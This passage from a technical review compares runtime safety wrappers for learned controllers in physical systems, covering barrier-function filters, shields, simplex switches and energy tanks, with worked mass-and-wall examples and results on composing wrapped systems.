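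$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - s)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < s \le 1$$

With $s = 1$ the filter intervenes only when the next state would leave the set, while with $s = 0.1$ it also keeps the margin from shrinking by more than a tenth per step. The filter took at most 28.04 microseconds on an electric motor drive that needed a new command every 150 microseconds.

When a plant has too many variables for these methods, Wang and colleagues recommend training a neural network to represent the barrier or the function $V$. Engineers then have to show that the trained function satisfies its conditions, which brings back some of the problem the wrapper was meant to remove. Wabersich and colleagues also offer a learned approximation for very tight time limits, but their formal guarantee applies to the exact version.

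### When no command satisfies the filter

The theorem assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution. It may have none if the barrier depends only on position. A force changes a machine's velocity immediately but its position only through that velocity, so $\nabla h^\top g$ is zero everywhere and the command has no effect on $\dot h$. Hobbs and colleagues show that this happens even to a vehicle with unlimited thrust, and Califano notes that it rules out position-only barriers for mechanical systems in general.

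The usual remedy is a high-order barrier, which Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) build into *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*. It differentiates until the command appears. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from an obstacle and approaching at speed $v$, the designer starts from $h = d$ and defines

$$\psi_1 = \dot h + k_1 h = k_1 d - v$$

The derivative of $\psi_1$ contains the acceleration, so the filter can enforce $\dot\psi_1 + k_2 \psi_1 \ge 0$. That keeps $\psi_1$ non-negative, which keeps $d$ non-negative. The safe set is now smaller because it contains only states with $v \le k_1 d$.

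This construction ignores the braking limit. At the edge of the new set, where $v = k_1 d$, staying inside requires a deceleration of at least $k_1 v$. With $k_1 = 1$ per second, a vehicle at 20 metres per second would have to slow at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. If its brakes can provide only 5 metres per second squared, no available command satisfies the filter. A barrier built from the true stopping distance avoids this problem because it includes the braking limit.

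Barriers that are each valid alone can also conflict. Suppose a car has a wall ahead and a lorry close behind. The barrier for the wall might require the car to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, while the barrier for the lorry allows at most 2. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse such cases exactly in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Along any one direction of command, each barrier sets either a lower or an upper bound. A solution exists only if the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound and the interval between them overlaps the range the actuators can deliver.

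When the plant and limits are linear and the actuator limits on the relevant directions are independent, these comparisons define a region with flat faces. Designers can compute this region in advance and use a linear program to check whether it covers the whole safe set. Raising the last constant in a high-order barrier ($k_2$ above) loosens the constraint inside the safe set, which removes some conflicts. Mousavi and colleagues also identify conflicts that remain for every value of $k_2$. To remove those, the designer has to change something else, such as $k_1$ or the limits themselves.

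Whether the filter's optimization problem has a solution at a given state does not depend on the nominal command, so a learned controller cannot make the problem unsolvable there by issuing a bizarre command. But it can steer the plant to a state where the constraints conflict, if the designer has left any such states in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller ready for when the solver finds no solution, which amounts to adding a simplex switch to the filter.

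The theorem also does not guarantee that the plant will reach a useful state, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) describes filters that create unwanted equilibria, cycles and unbounded trajectories.

### A shield as the solution to a game

A shield's finite model is a graph of states and moves, on which the controller plays its game against the environment. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the game with a drone on a grid of city blocks. On each turn the controller chooses a direction, and then the wind, as the opponent, chooses any outcome the model allows. The controller loses if the drone ever enters a cell containing a building.

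An algorithm solves the game by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Add every state from which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a reply that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

Because the graph is finite, this process stops, in time proportional to the size of the graph. In the part of the drone model that Könighofer and colleagues work through, the drone can fly north or east, and a south-west wind can push it diagonally. The cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind can cause a crash whichever move the drone makes. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two moves, then in three.

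The unmarked states form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action keeps the system in the region whatever the environment does, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked the state. The winning region is therefore also a control-invariant set, for a discrete system with an adversarial environment. Shields are built for the worst case. In their basic forms, CBF filters and simplex switches assume that the current state and action determine the next state, and designers have to account for disturbances separately.

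At runtime, the shield permits an action only if every possible response to it keeps the plant in the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive shield as the one allowing the largest set of actions in every state. This shield blocks an action only if, in the model, the action could lead to a violation that the controller could no longer prevent.

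Giving the controller a list of permitted actions suits learning algorithms that can accept forbidden actions as an extra input. Replacing a forbidden action after the controller chooses it works with almost any controller, but careless replacement can slow learning. If the controller chooses "north" and the shield substitutes "west", the training program has to credit the reward to "west", or the controller will wrongly associate that reward with "north". The shield can substitute the permitted action most similar to the original, or the controller's second choice.

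Designers enforce a timing rule, such as the three-second rule for the valve, by translating it into a small automaton that tracks how long the valve has been open and combining that automaton with the plant model. Each state of the game then contains both the plant's condition and the automaton's count. A CBF filter or simplex switch can enforce such a rule only if someone adds a similar count to its state.

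### The shield's model

Physical plants have continuous positions and speeds, so designers must first divide the state space into cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) solves the game on such a grid and proves that the resulting guarantee carries over to the original system. This requires the moves out of each cell to include every state the plant could reach from any point in it. Large cells make the analysis pessimistic, because a few bad points can cause a whole cell to be ruled unsafe, but smaller cells make the game larger to solve.

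Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle models with billions of states. If each variable is divided into ten intervals, nine variables give a billion cells and sixteen give 10^16. Designers reduce the number of states by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety. The drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, while the learned controller still uses both.

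Alshiekh and colleagues require the finite model to be conservative, meaning it must allow everything the real environment can do. It may allow more, but this leads to unnecessary interventions. If the model omits something the environment can do, the proof no longer applies to the real plant. For example, a shield computed for a south-west wind might approve a flight along the north side of a building, where a gust from the north could cause a crash.

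A fully adversarial model can also leave no winning region. For example, if any sensor might fail at any moment, there may be no safe action. Designers can then assign probabilities to the environment's moves and have the shield block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. They usually calculate this risk over a fixed number of steps, because an accident with even a tiny chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

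Safe actions are harder to define when outcomes are probabilistic. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which action A is harmless, action B has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 10 per cent. Taking B once is acceptable. But a shield that evaluates each step separately, assuming that the controller will choose A from then on, would allow B every time, for a total risk of about 34 per cent. To stay within the limit, the shield has to account for risks already taken.

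### The region from which a backup can recover

A simplex switch starts from one particular backup controller, $u_b$. Its recoverable region is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{x : \text{the plant stays in } \mathcal{C} \text{ for all later time under } u_b\}$$

This region is forward invariant under the backup, because every later point on a safe recovery is also the start of a safe recovery. It can be much smaller than the viability kernel. For example, if the backup can only brake, $\mathcal{R}$ excludes any state from which only a sharp left turn would keep the system safe.

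The monitor tests the state that the nominal command would produce. If $F(x,u)$ is the model's prediction one step ahead, the switching rule is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{nom}}) \in \mathcal{R} \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Checking only the current state would be too late, because a plant just inside the region could leave it before the next check.

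The explicit version of simplex uses a region that designers compute in advance. They often look for an energy-like function that always decreases under the backup controller, then define the region as all states where the function is below some level. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a damped mass on a spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. Their region is an ellipse covering about 69 per cent of the permitted square. The backup can also recover from some states outside the ellipse, so the switch would intervene unnecessarily there. For example, the backup returns a mass at rest at 0.95, just outside the ellipse, to the centre without breaking a limit.

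At each step, the implicit version predicts where the nominal command would lead, then simulates the backup from there for $N$ steps. It accepts the command if every simulated state satisfies the constraints and the last one lies in a backup set $\mathcal{B}$, a small region in which designers have already shown the backup can keep the plant forever. A simulation of limited length can therefore establish safety for unlimited time. For a car, $\mathcal{B}$ might be the states in which it is parked somewhere safe; for an aeroplane, a circling pattern; and for a spacecraft, a safe orbit.

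With simulation, designers don't have to compute a large region, and they can adapt to changed conditions easily, for example by adding a new obstacle to the simulator. But simulation depends more heavily on the model. Errors build up along the predicted path, so a 30-second recovery is harder to forecast than a 3-second one. A larger backup set shortens the simulation but requires more analysis beforehand. The simulator also checks only separate moments in time, so a path could break a rule between two of them unless designers use short steps or add a margin. To allow for disturbances, designers have to replace the single path with a tube containing every path the plant might take.

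CBF filters also have an implicit version, which places a barrier constraint on each point of the simulated recovery and adjusts the command just enough to satisfy them all. This requires calculating how each future point would shift if the present state changed slightly, so the backup controller must be smooth. A plain switch does not have this requirement because it uses only the predicted states, not their derivatives. For the same reason, Ravaioli and colleagues let their simplex wrappers call an external flight simulator.

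### Giving control back

After the backup takes over, an unlatched switch returns control to the learned controller as soon as its command passes the test again. The switch needs no memory and runs the learned controller as much as possible, but it is prone to chatter.

A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed delay, a particular position or a human operator's approval. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, for instance, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Both policies are safe by the same induction, because the backup can keep the plant inside $\mathcal{R}$ for as long as it has control. Latching prevents chatter, but the plant spends more time away from its task.

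### Checking the plan instead of the backup

A simplex switch with a region computed in advance needs a backup that engineers have analysed, and for a complicated plant that can be nearly as hard as analysing the learned controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each recovery plan before relying on it. The planner that writes the plans can then be a neural network too. Each control step runs as follows:

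1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup planner writes a finite list of commands that begins with the proposed one.
3. A decision module simulates the list. It accepts the list only if the plant obeys every rule throughout and would go on doing so if the last command were repeated forever.
4. If the module accepts the list, it stores it in place of the old plan. If it rejects the list or runs out of time, it keeps the old plan.
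5. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

The proof is by induction on the stored plan. Engineers supply a safe plan at the start. After the plant carries out the first command of a safe plan, what remains is a plan that is safe from the next state. The decision module replaces the stored plan only with one it has checked. The plant therefore always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the learned controller and the planner produce. The proof assumes that the decision module and the model are correct.

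A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about when the wrapper doesn't intervene. It passes all of the learned controller's commands if each one leaves a safe continuation, the planner always finds such a continuation when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real planners sometimes miss safe continuations, so the wrapper will sometimes override a command that was safe.

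They tested the method on simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and flew at 807 feet (246 metres) per second towards the opposite side, so they would all have met in the middle. The main controller only followed waypoints. For the planner, they used neural networks compressed from the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They ran the networks between every pair of aircraft, although the original design was for only two aircraft.

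With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex was set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, and the closest pair came within 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. The aircraft circled as if in a roundabout, though nobody had programmed this. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on a wide detour, never closer than 5,342 feet, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter and come within 1,600 feet of each other.

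A margin of half a foot is plausible only in a simulation where the aircraft behave as the decision module predicts. Real aircraft would need a buffer for wind and modelling error. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for such errors by computing every state the robots might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. But the robots had simple linear dynamics. The calculation is much harder for aircraft, and the team doubted that an existing tool for it would scale to the 240 variables of the fifteen-aircraft case.

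Computing time limits the method even without uncertainty. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. Between commands, the laptop could therefore simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, or about 7 seconds for each of the fifteen if one processor handled them in turn. If the computation overran, the aircraft would continue on their stored plans and the safety guarantee would still hold, but they would spend more time following backup plans and less time heading for their destinations.

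### Model requirements and online cost

| Wrapper | What it needs | Work in advance | Work at each control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF filter (explicit) | Equations of motion affine in the command; a valid barrier; enough actuator authority | Find the barrier and check that the constraints never conflict | Solve a small quadratic program |
| Shield | A finite model that allows everything the real environment can do; a safety rule | Solve the game, in time proportional to the model's size | Look up which actions are permitted |
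| Simplex, region computed in advance | A one-step prediction; an analysed backup controller | Compute a region that is invariant under the backup | Predict one step and test whether the result is in the region |
| Simplex, recovery simulated online | A simulator accurate over the whole recovery; a backup controller; a small backup set | Prove that the plant can stay in the backup set | Simulate the recovery |
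| Black-Box Simplex | An accurate simulator; an unverified planner; one safe plan to start from | Verify the decision module | Generate a new plan and simulate it |

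## One faulty command under each wrapper

A 1-kilogram mass sits at rest at $x = -2$ on a frictionless track, 2 metres from a wall at $x = 0$. The motor can push with up to 1 newton in either direction, and a faulty controller always commands the full newton towards the wall. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published experimental results. The closest published comparison is a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, who ran simplex switches and barrier filters on the same mass and wall, starting from $x = -1.75$.

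Without a wrapper, the mass accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, so after $t$ seconds its speed is $v = t$, and at any point on the way

$$v^2 = 2(x + 2)$$

It reaches the wall after 2 seconds at 2 metres per second, with 2 joules of kinetic energy.

### A tank holding half a joule

The motor does 1 joule of work for every metre the mass travels. A 0.5-joule tank is therefore empty after half a metre, at $x = -1.5$, where the mass is moving at 1 metre per second. The wrapper then cuts the force to zero, but nothing slows the mass, so it coasts the remaining 1.5 metres. It hits the wall at 2.5 seconds with 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, instead of the 2 joules it would have had without the wrapper.

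A smaller budget makes the collision gentler and later but does not prevent it. With 0.005 joules, the mass moves at 10 centimetres per second and reaches the wall after about 20 seconds. With more than 2 joules in the tank, the wrapper never intervenes, because the mass hits the wall before the tank empties.

### A switch to full braking

The simplex wrapper's backup controller brakes at 1 newton until the mass stops, then holds it there. The wrapper is latched, so the faulty controller does not get control back. At full braking the mass needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, and it has $-x$ metres left. The last moment to switch is when the two are equal:

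$$\frac{v^2}{2} = x + 2 = -x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = -1$$

At that point, 1.41 seconds into the run, the mass is moving at 1.41 metres per second. The force jumps from $+1$ to $-1$ newton, and the mass stops exactly at the wall at 2.83 seconds.

A real monitor checks at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the last state it accepts is $x = -1.02$ at 1.4 metres per second, because after one more step at full push the mass could no longer stop before the wall. Braking from that last accepted state stops the mass 4 centimetres short of the wall.

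### A filter that starts early

The filter uses $h = -2x - v^2$ whenever the mass is moving towards the wall. This is the same stopping-distance condition in another form: $h$ is zero when the mass has just enough room to stop. With force $u$, the chain rule gives $\dot h = -2v(1 + u)$. Setting the barrier condition's rate to 1 per second, so that $\dot h \ge -h$, limits the force to

$$u \le \frac{h}{2v} - 1$$

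While $h$ is non-negative, this limit is never below $-1$ newton, so the brakes can always meet it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) builds a barrier from the stopping distance in the same way.

Under full push, $h = 4 - 2v^2$. The limit first falls below 1 newton when $h = 4v$, which gives $v = \sqrt{3} - 1$, or 0.73 metres per second, at $x = -1.73$. The filter therefore starts to trim the force after 0.73 seconds, about half the time the simplex wrapper takes to switch.

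The rest of the run is gradual:

- At about 1.2 seconds the force reaches zero and the speed peaks at 0.91 metres per second. The mass is at $x = -1.32$.
- Braking is hardest at about 2.5 seconds, when it reaches 0.48 newtons, less than half of what the motor can deliver.
- At 2.83 seconds, when the simplex wrapper has already brought its mass to rest, this one is 23 centimetres from the wall and still moving at 0.32 metres per second.
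- At 5 seconds it is 2 centimetres away.

In this model the mass never reaches the wall. Once the filter is active, $h$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ every second, and close to the wall the remaining distance is almost exactly $h/2$. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) shows the same exponential decay in a simulation of an object driven at a wall, although there the controller sets the object's velocity directly.

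A higher rate makes the filter behave more like the switch. At 10 per second, the filter first trims the force at $x = -1.13$, when the mass is moving at 1.32 metres per second.

### A shield with three forces to choose from

The shield limits the force to $-1$, 0 or $+1$ newton and holds each choice for half a second. It blocks any force that would leave the mass unable to stop in time, and substitutes the permitted force closest to the controller's command. The mass may touch the wall at zero speed.

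| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Permitted forces (N) | Force applied (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −1, 0, +1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −1.875 | 0.5 | −1, 0, +1 | +1 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1, 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1, 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | −1, 0 | 0 |

The shield first blocks the push at 1 second. Another half-second of full push would put the mass at $x = -0.875$, moving at 1.5 metres per second, and it would need 1.125 metres to stop. Coasting is still safe, so the shield lets the mass coast until 2 seconds and then brakes.

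Much of this early intervention comes from the long time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the shield would first block the push at 1.4 seconds, the same time as the simplex monitor that checks ten times a second.

The example also makes the shield look better than it would on most plants, because every state at a decision time falls on a grid of eighths of a metre and halves of a metre per second. Most plants' states don't fall on such a grid, so a shield has to allow or block a command for a whole cell of states at once, as *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) does. Suppose the cells here were half a metre wide and half a metre per second tall. At 0.5 seconds, the mass would share a cell with the state $x = -1.55$ at 0.95 metres per second. From that state, another half-second of full push leads to $x = -0.95$ at 1.45 metres per second,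 which is too fast to stop. The shield would therefore have to block the push for the whole cell, half a second earlier than in the table.

Brorholt and colleagues work with plants whose possible moves between cells cannot be calculated exactly. They instead simulate from sample points in each cell, which makes the shield practical to compute but its guarantee only statistical.

### An unmodelled push

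Now suppose something the designers left out, such as a slight slope or a steady wind, pushes the mass towards the wall with a force of 0.3 newtons.

If the push begins just as the simplex wrapper switches at $x = -1$, the switch is too late. The brakes supply 1 newton, but the push reduces the net braking force to 0.7 newtons. The mass starts with $v^2 = 2$ and loses $2 \times 0.7 \times 1 = 1.4$ over the last metre, so it hits the wall at $\sqrt{0.6}$, about 0.77 metres per second. If the push acts from the start, the mass gathers speed faster and the monitor switches earlier, at $x = -1.13$, but the mass still hits the wall at 0.82 metres per second.

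The filter also fails, though less severely. With the push acting from the start, $h$ falls faster than the filter's model predicts. It reaches zero when the mass is about 8 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.39 metres per second. After that, no available force satisfies the barrier condition. If the wrapper then brakes fully, the mass hits the wall at about 0.2 metres per second.

The push also moves the mass off the shield's grid, so the table above no longer lists its states. A shield that applied the same stopping-distance test to the measured state would let the mass hit at about 0.35 metres per second. At 2.5 seconds the shield would permit coasting, because in its model a coasting mass does not speed up.

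The tank still cuts the motor at $x = -1.5$, after the motor has done the same 0.5 joules of work. The push does another $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ joules over the whole run, so the mass hits the wall with 1.1 joules, at 1.48 metres per second. The tank's inequality holds anyway, because it limits the rise in the combined energy of mass and tank to what the surroundings supply. That energy rises from 0.5 joules at the start, all in the tank, to 1.1 at impact, all in the mass, and the increase is exactly the 0.6 joules from the push.

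So the guarantee failed for the three state-based wrappers and held for the tank. The invariance theorems are still true, but they assume that the model predicts the next state correctly, which it does not do here. The tank's theorem allows for any outside force because it treats that force as energy arriving through a separate port. But it does not guarantee that an impact stays within 0.5 joules. That figure was correct only while the motor was the sole source of energy, and even a tank that started empty would have allowed an impact of 0.6 joules.

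An error in the mass has a similar effect. If the mass is really 2 kilograms and there is no push, the tank still limits the impact to 0.5 joules because it doesn't use the mass. The simplex monitor, still set for 1 kilogram, switches at $x = -0.67$, and the impact is 0.67 joules.

### Timing, abruptness and information

The last column assumes that the push acts from the start.

| Wrapper | First intervention, no push | Change in force | Information used | Result, no push | Impact speed with push |
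|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | None | None | Hits at 2 m/s | 2.28 m/s |
| Energy tank, 0.5 J | 1.0 s, at −1.5 m | One jump, +1 to 0 N | Motor force and distance moved | Hits at 1 m/s | 1.48 m/s |
| Simplex switch | 1.41 s, at −1 m | One jump, +1 to −1 N | Position, speed, wall location, mass, braking limit | Stops at the wall at 2.83 s | 0.82 m/s |
| CBF filter, rate 1 | 0.73 s, at −1.73 m | Gradual, from +1 N to −0.48 N and back towards zero | As for simplex, plus the barrier's rate of change | Approaches the wall but never reaches it | About 0.2 m/s |
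| Shield, 0.5 s steps | 1.0 s, at −1.5 m | Two jumps, +1 to 0 to −1 N | As for simplex, worked into a table beforehand | Stops at the wall at 3 s | About 0.35 m/s |

With the push, the energy tank allows the hardest impact among the wrappers, even though it is the only one whose guarantee still holds. It doesn't take the wall's position into account and never brakes the mass. The filter softens the impact by slowing the mass early, but it doesn't guarantee a soft impact. As the filter's rate rises, the impact speed approaches the switch's 0.82 metres per second.

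### Repairing the margin

To repair the switch, the designer assumes the worst push in advance. If it could be as strong as 0.3 newtons, the monitor should count on only 0.7 newtons of net braking and require

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.7} \le -x$$

With the margin in place and the push acting from the start, the wrapper switches at $x = -1.3$, when the mass is moving at 1.35 metres per second, and the mass stops at the wall. Without the push, the wrapper switches at $x = -1.18$ and the mass stops 35 centimetres short of the wall, so the margin reduces the usable track even when it isn't needed.

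To handle the push, the designer has to shrink the filter's safe set as well as add a term to its condition. Hobbs and colleagues define a robust barrier as one whose condition some command can satisfy under every disturbance in a given range. The original $h$ is not robust because, at the edge of its safe set, cancelling the push would take 1.3 newtons of braking and the motor can supply only 1. Using $h = -1.4x - v^2$, which accounts for the weaker net braking, shrinks the set so that the filter can meet its condition at every state in it.

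Few plants allow such a simple stopping-distance formula. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method and tests it on the same mass and wall with a disturbance of size 0.08. The filter simulates the backup's path without the disturbance, then surrounds each point on the path with a ball large enough to contain the true state. Every ball must stay clear of the wall, and the last one must contain only states where the mass is at rest or moving away from the wall. The filter kept the mass safe in the paper's simulation.

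The balls can be much larger than necessary because the general formula makes their radius grow exponentially with time. For a 0.3-newton push during 1.41 seconds of braking, the formula gives a radius of 0.93. Direct calculation gives errors of 0.3 metres in position and 0.42 metres per second in speed, a combined distance of about 0.52. Because the balls keep growing, simulating further ahead enlarges the usable safe set only up to a point, then shrinks it. Tighter formulas exist for linear plants like this one.

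Estimating the disturbance while the plant is running can also recover some of the lost track. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that compares the measured motion with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to the disturbance. In the mass-and-wall example, the ordinary backup filter violated the safety limit. The worst-case filter and the estimating filter both kept the mass safe, but the estimating filter let it move faster. When the disturbance was constant, the estimate converged to the true value and the uncertainty disappeared.

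The estimating filter still needs preset limits on the disturbance's size and rate of change. A push stronger than the designer allowed for would again make it brake too late. Against a push of 1 newton or more, no margin would help, because the brakes could not slow the mass.

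## What survives when wrapped systems are connected

The mass on its track operated alone, but many systems are connected, such as two arms carrying one beam, cars following each other down a lane, or a planner sending targets to a steering controller inside a single robot. Engineers would like to prove each wrapped system safe on its own and keep those proofs when they connect the systems. They nearly can with passivity, but with the other three wrappers, the proof for each system has to include something about the systems connected to it.

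### Adding two passive systems

Suppose two robot arms grip each other's hands. The hands share a velocity $v$, and the second arm pushes the first with force $F$. By Newton's third law, the first pushes the second with $-F$. The surroundings also deliver power $P_1$ and $P_2$ to the arms at other points. If both arms are passive, with storage functions $V_1$ and $V_2$, then

$$\dot V_1 \le F v + P_1, \qquad \dot V_2 \le -F v + P_2$$

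Adding the two lines cancels the power that passes between the hands:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(V_1 + V_2) \le P_1 + P_2$$

The pair is therefore passive, and its storage function is the sum of the two systems' storage functions. For an arm with an energy tank, $V$ includes both the arm's mechanical energy and the energy in the tank.

The proof doesn't use either arm's mass, friction or controller. If engineers retrain one arm's neural network, they don't have to recheck the other arm or the pair. The same argument applies if they connect more arms, in a chain, a ring or any other pattern.

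The cancellation holds only if the two port variables multiply to give power and both arms use the same pair with consistent signs. Force times position, for example, is not power, so the theorem does not cover a link that exchanges those two signals.

The link must also preserve power. A gearbox does so because it multiplies force and divides speed by the same factor, but a remote-controlled digger may not. Suppose the digger's bucket copies the velocity of the operator's handle, but the handle reflects only a tenth of the bucket's force. One joule of work at the handle then becomes 10 joules at the bucket, with the digger's engine supplying the other 9. This constant scale factor does not make the pair unstable, since designers can weight the two storage functions to restore the cancellation. But a 5-joule budget on the handle now allows 50 joules of work at the bucket.

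### How a delay creates energy

The proof also assumes that both sides exchange force and velocity at the same instant. Suppose an operator moves a handle, and a distant robot hand attached to a spring copies its position after a delay $T$. The spring's force takes another $T$ to come back. The operator therefore feels a spring whose force is out of date by $2T$: too weak on the way in and too strong on the way out. If the handle moves as $A \sin \omega t$ and the spring has stiffness $k$, the operator receives this much net energy in every cycle:

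$$\pi k A^2 \sin(2\omega T)$$

With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, an amplitude of 1 centimetre, one cycle per second and a delay of 50 milliseconds each way, the extra energy is about 0.18 joules per cycle. The spring is passive and returns only the energy it stored, so the extra energy comes from the motors at the two ends, which reproduce delayed signals. The oscillation grows unless something absorbs this energy.

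Sampling has the same effect on a smaller scale. A controller that updates its force every millisecond and holds it in between is half a millisecond late on average. For the same spring and motion, this delay creates about 1 millijoule of energy per cycle. Damping of 0.5 newton-seconds per metre would absorb that energy, compared with about 94 newton-seconds per metre for the 100-millisecond round trip.

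The standard repair is to send different signals. Each end combines its force and velocity into two *wave variables*:

$$p = \frac{F + b v}{\sqrt{2b}}, \qquad r = \frac{F - b v}{\sqrt{2b}}$$

Here $b$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Multiplying out gives $Fv = \tfrac12(p^2 - r^2)$, so the power is the difference between an outgoing wave and a returning one. The handle sends $p$, the robot sends back $r$, and each end works out its own force or velocity from the wave that arrives. If the link starts empty, the net energy that it has taken in by time $t$ is

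$$\frac12 \int_{t-T}^{t} \left(p_1^2 + r_2^2\right) ds \ge 0$$

where $p_1$ is the wave leaving the handle and $r_2$ the wave leaving the robot. The integral is the energy of the signals still in transit. It is never negative, so the link cannot give out more than it has received. This holds for any constant delay, and neither end needs to know how long the delay is.

Network delays vary. When the delay grows, the arriving signal stretches and carries more energy than the sender put into it, so designers scale it down. They also have to replace lost messages with zero, because repeating the last value can create energy. Even a perfect wave link makes the remote object feel softer and heavier to the operator as the delay increases.

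Another repair is to have each end send the total energy it has absorbed, and have the other end keep the total it releases within the latest figure received. Because the total absorbed never falls, a late figure can only be too low, so delay makes the link more conservative but not unsafe.

### Budgets add up

Passivity is easy to combine because the connected systems' stored energies add, but this means their energy budgets add too. If $N$ robots each start at rest with $E$ joules in the tank, the surroundings can extract up to $NE$ joules from the group, and under the theorem all of it could come out in one place.

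Suppose four robots push a 10-kilogram crate across a smooth floor, each with a 5-joule energy tank. One robot could bring the crate to 1 metre per second. Together they could bring it to 2 metres per second, with 20 joules of kinetic energy, and no wrapper would detect a violation because each robot would have used no more than its own 5 joules. Power limits add up in the same way, so four 10-watt limits permit 40 watts.

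If the tanks refill, energy can also collect in one robot. The first robot spends its 5 joules on the crate, and the second brakes the crate and stores the energy in its own tank. If the third and fourth robots also spend their energy on the crate and the second brakes it each time, the second may end up with nearly 20 joules, which it could later spend on something else. Capping each tank or forbidding refills prevents this.

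To keep the group's total at $E$, designers can give each robot $E/N$, but a robot that does most of the lifting may then run out while the others have energy to spare. Alternatively, the robots can send each other budget in messages. If the sender subtracts the energy from its own budget before sending it, a late or lost message can only lower the total.

Since energy tanks don't limit force, two arms that squeeze a rigid box between them still need a separate force limit.

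### Small gains between barriers

A barrier proof depends on the equations of motion, and connecting another system adds a term to those equations. The unmodelled 0.3-newton push on the mass could equally have come from a second wrapped machine.

Control engineers describe the effect of such a push with input-to-state safety. A system with barrier $h$ has this property if it always stays in the enlarged set

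$$\{x : h(x) + \gamma(\|d\|) \ge 0\}$$

where $\|d\|$ is the largest size the disturbance $d$ reaches and $\gamma$ is a gain, an increasing function that is zero at zero. With no disturbance the system stays in its safe set. With a disturbance it may leave, but only by a limited amount.

If two such systems disturb each other, one system's excursion could enlarge the other's, which could then enlarge the first. A small-gain condition rules this out by requiring that disturbances shrink as they travel once round the loop. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2020), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems*, adapted the idea from stability theory to barriers. Their example has two states, each of which should stay non-negative:

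$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 - 0.24\,x_2 \sin(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,u_1^3$$
$$\dot x_2 = -x_2 - 0.16\,x_1 \sin(x_2 - x_1) - 0.5\,u_2$$

The inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ are disturbances from outside the pair. The gain from $x_2$ to $x_1$ can be found by considering when $x_1$ is at or below $-0.96|x_2|$. The term containing $x_2$ is then at most $0.24|x_2|$, and so at most a quarter of $|x_1|$. If $x_1$ is also at or below $-2|u_1|^3$, the last term is at most another quarter. The first term pushes $x_1$ back towards zero at rate $|x_1|$, so $x_1$ rises at a rate of at least $|x_1|/2$. The gain is therefore 0.96. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives 0.64.

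The product is $0.96 \times 0.64 = 0.6144$, which is below 1, so each trip round the loop reduces an excursion to at most about 61 per cent of its previous size. Lyu and colleagues conclude that, without outside disturbances, the pair stays in the set where both states are non-negative.

That conclusion is wrong for their own example. Start the pair at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$, with no outside disturbance. Both states are in their safe sets, but the first equation gives

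$$\dot x_1 = -0.24 \times 4 \times \sin(-4) \approx -0.73$$

so $x_1$ immediately becomes negative. It reaches about $-0.08$ before recovering.

The theorem measures the neighbour's influence by the absolute value of its barrier, so a neighbour deep inside its safe set, with $h_2 = 4$, counts as a large disturbance and allows the first system to leave its own set. The published proof misses this case because it considers only points where both barriers are zero or negative. The small gains guarantee only that the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ always shrinks, so both states settle to zero, but one of them may cross zero on the way.

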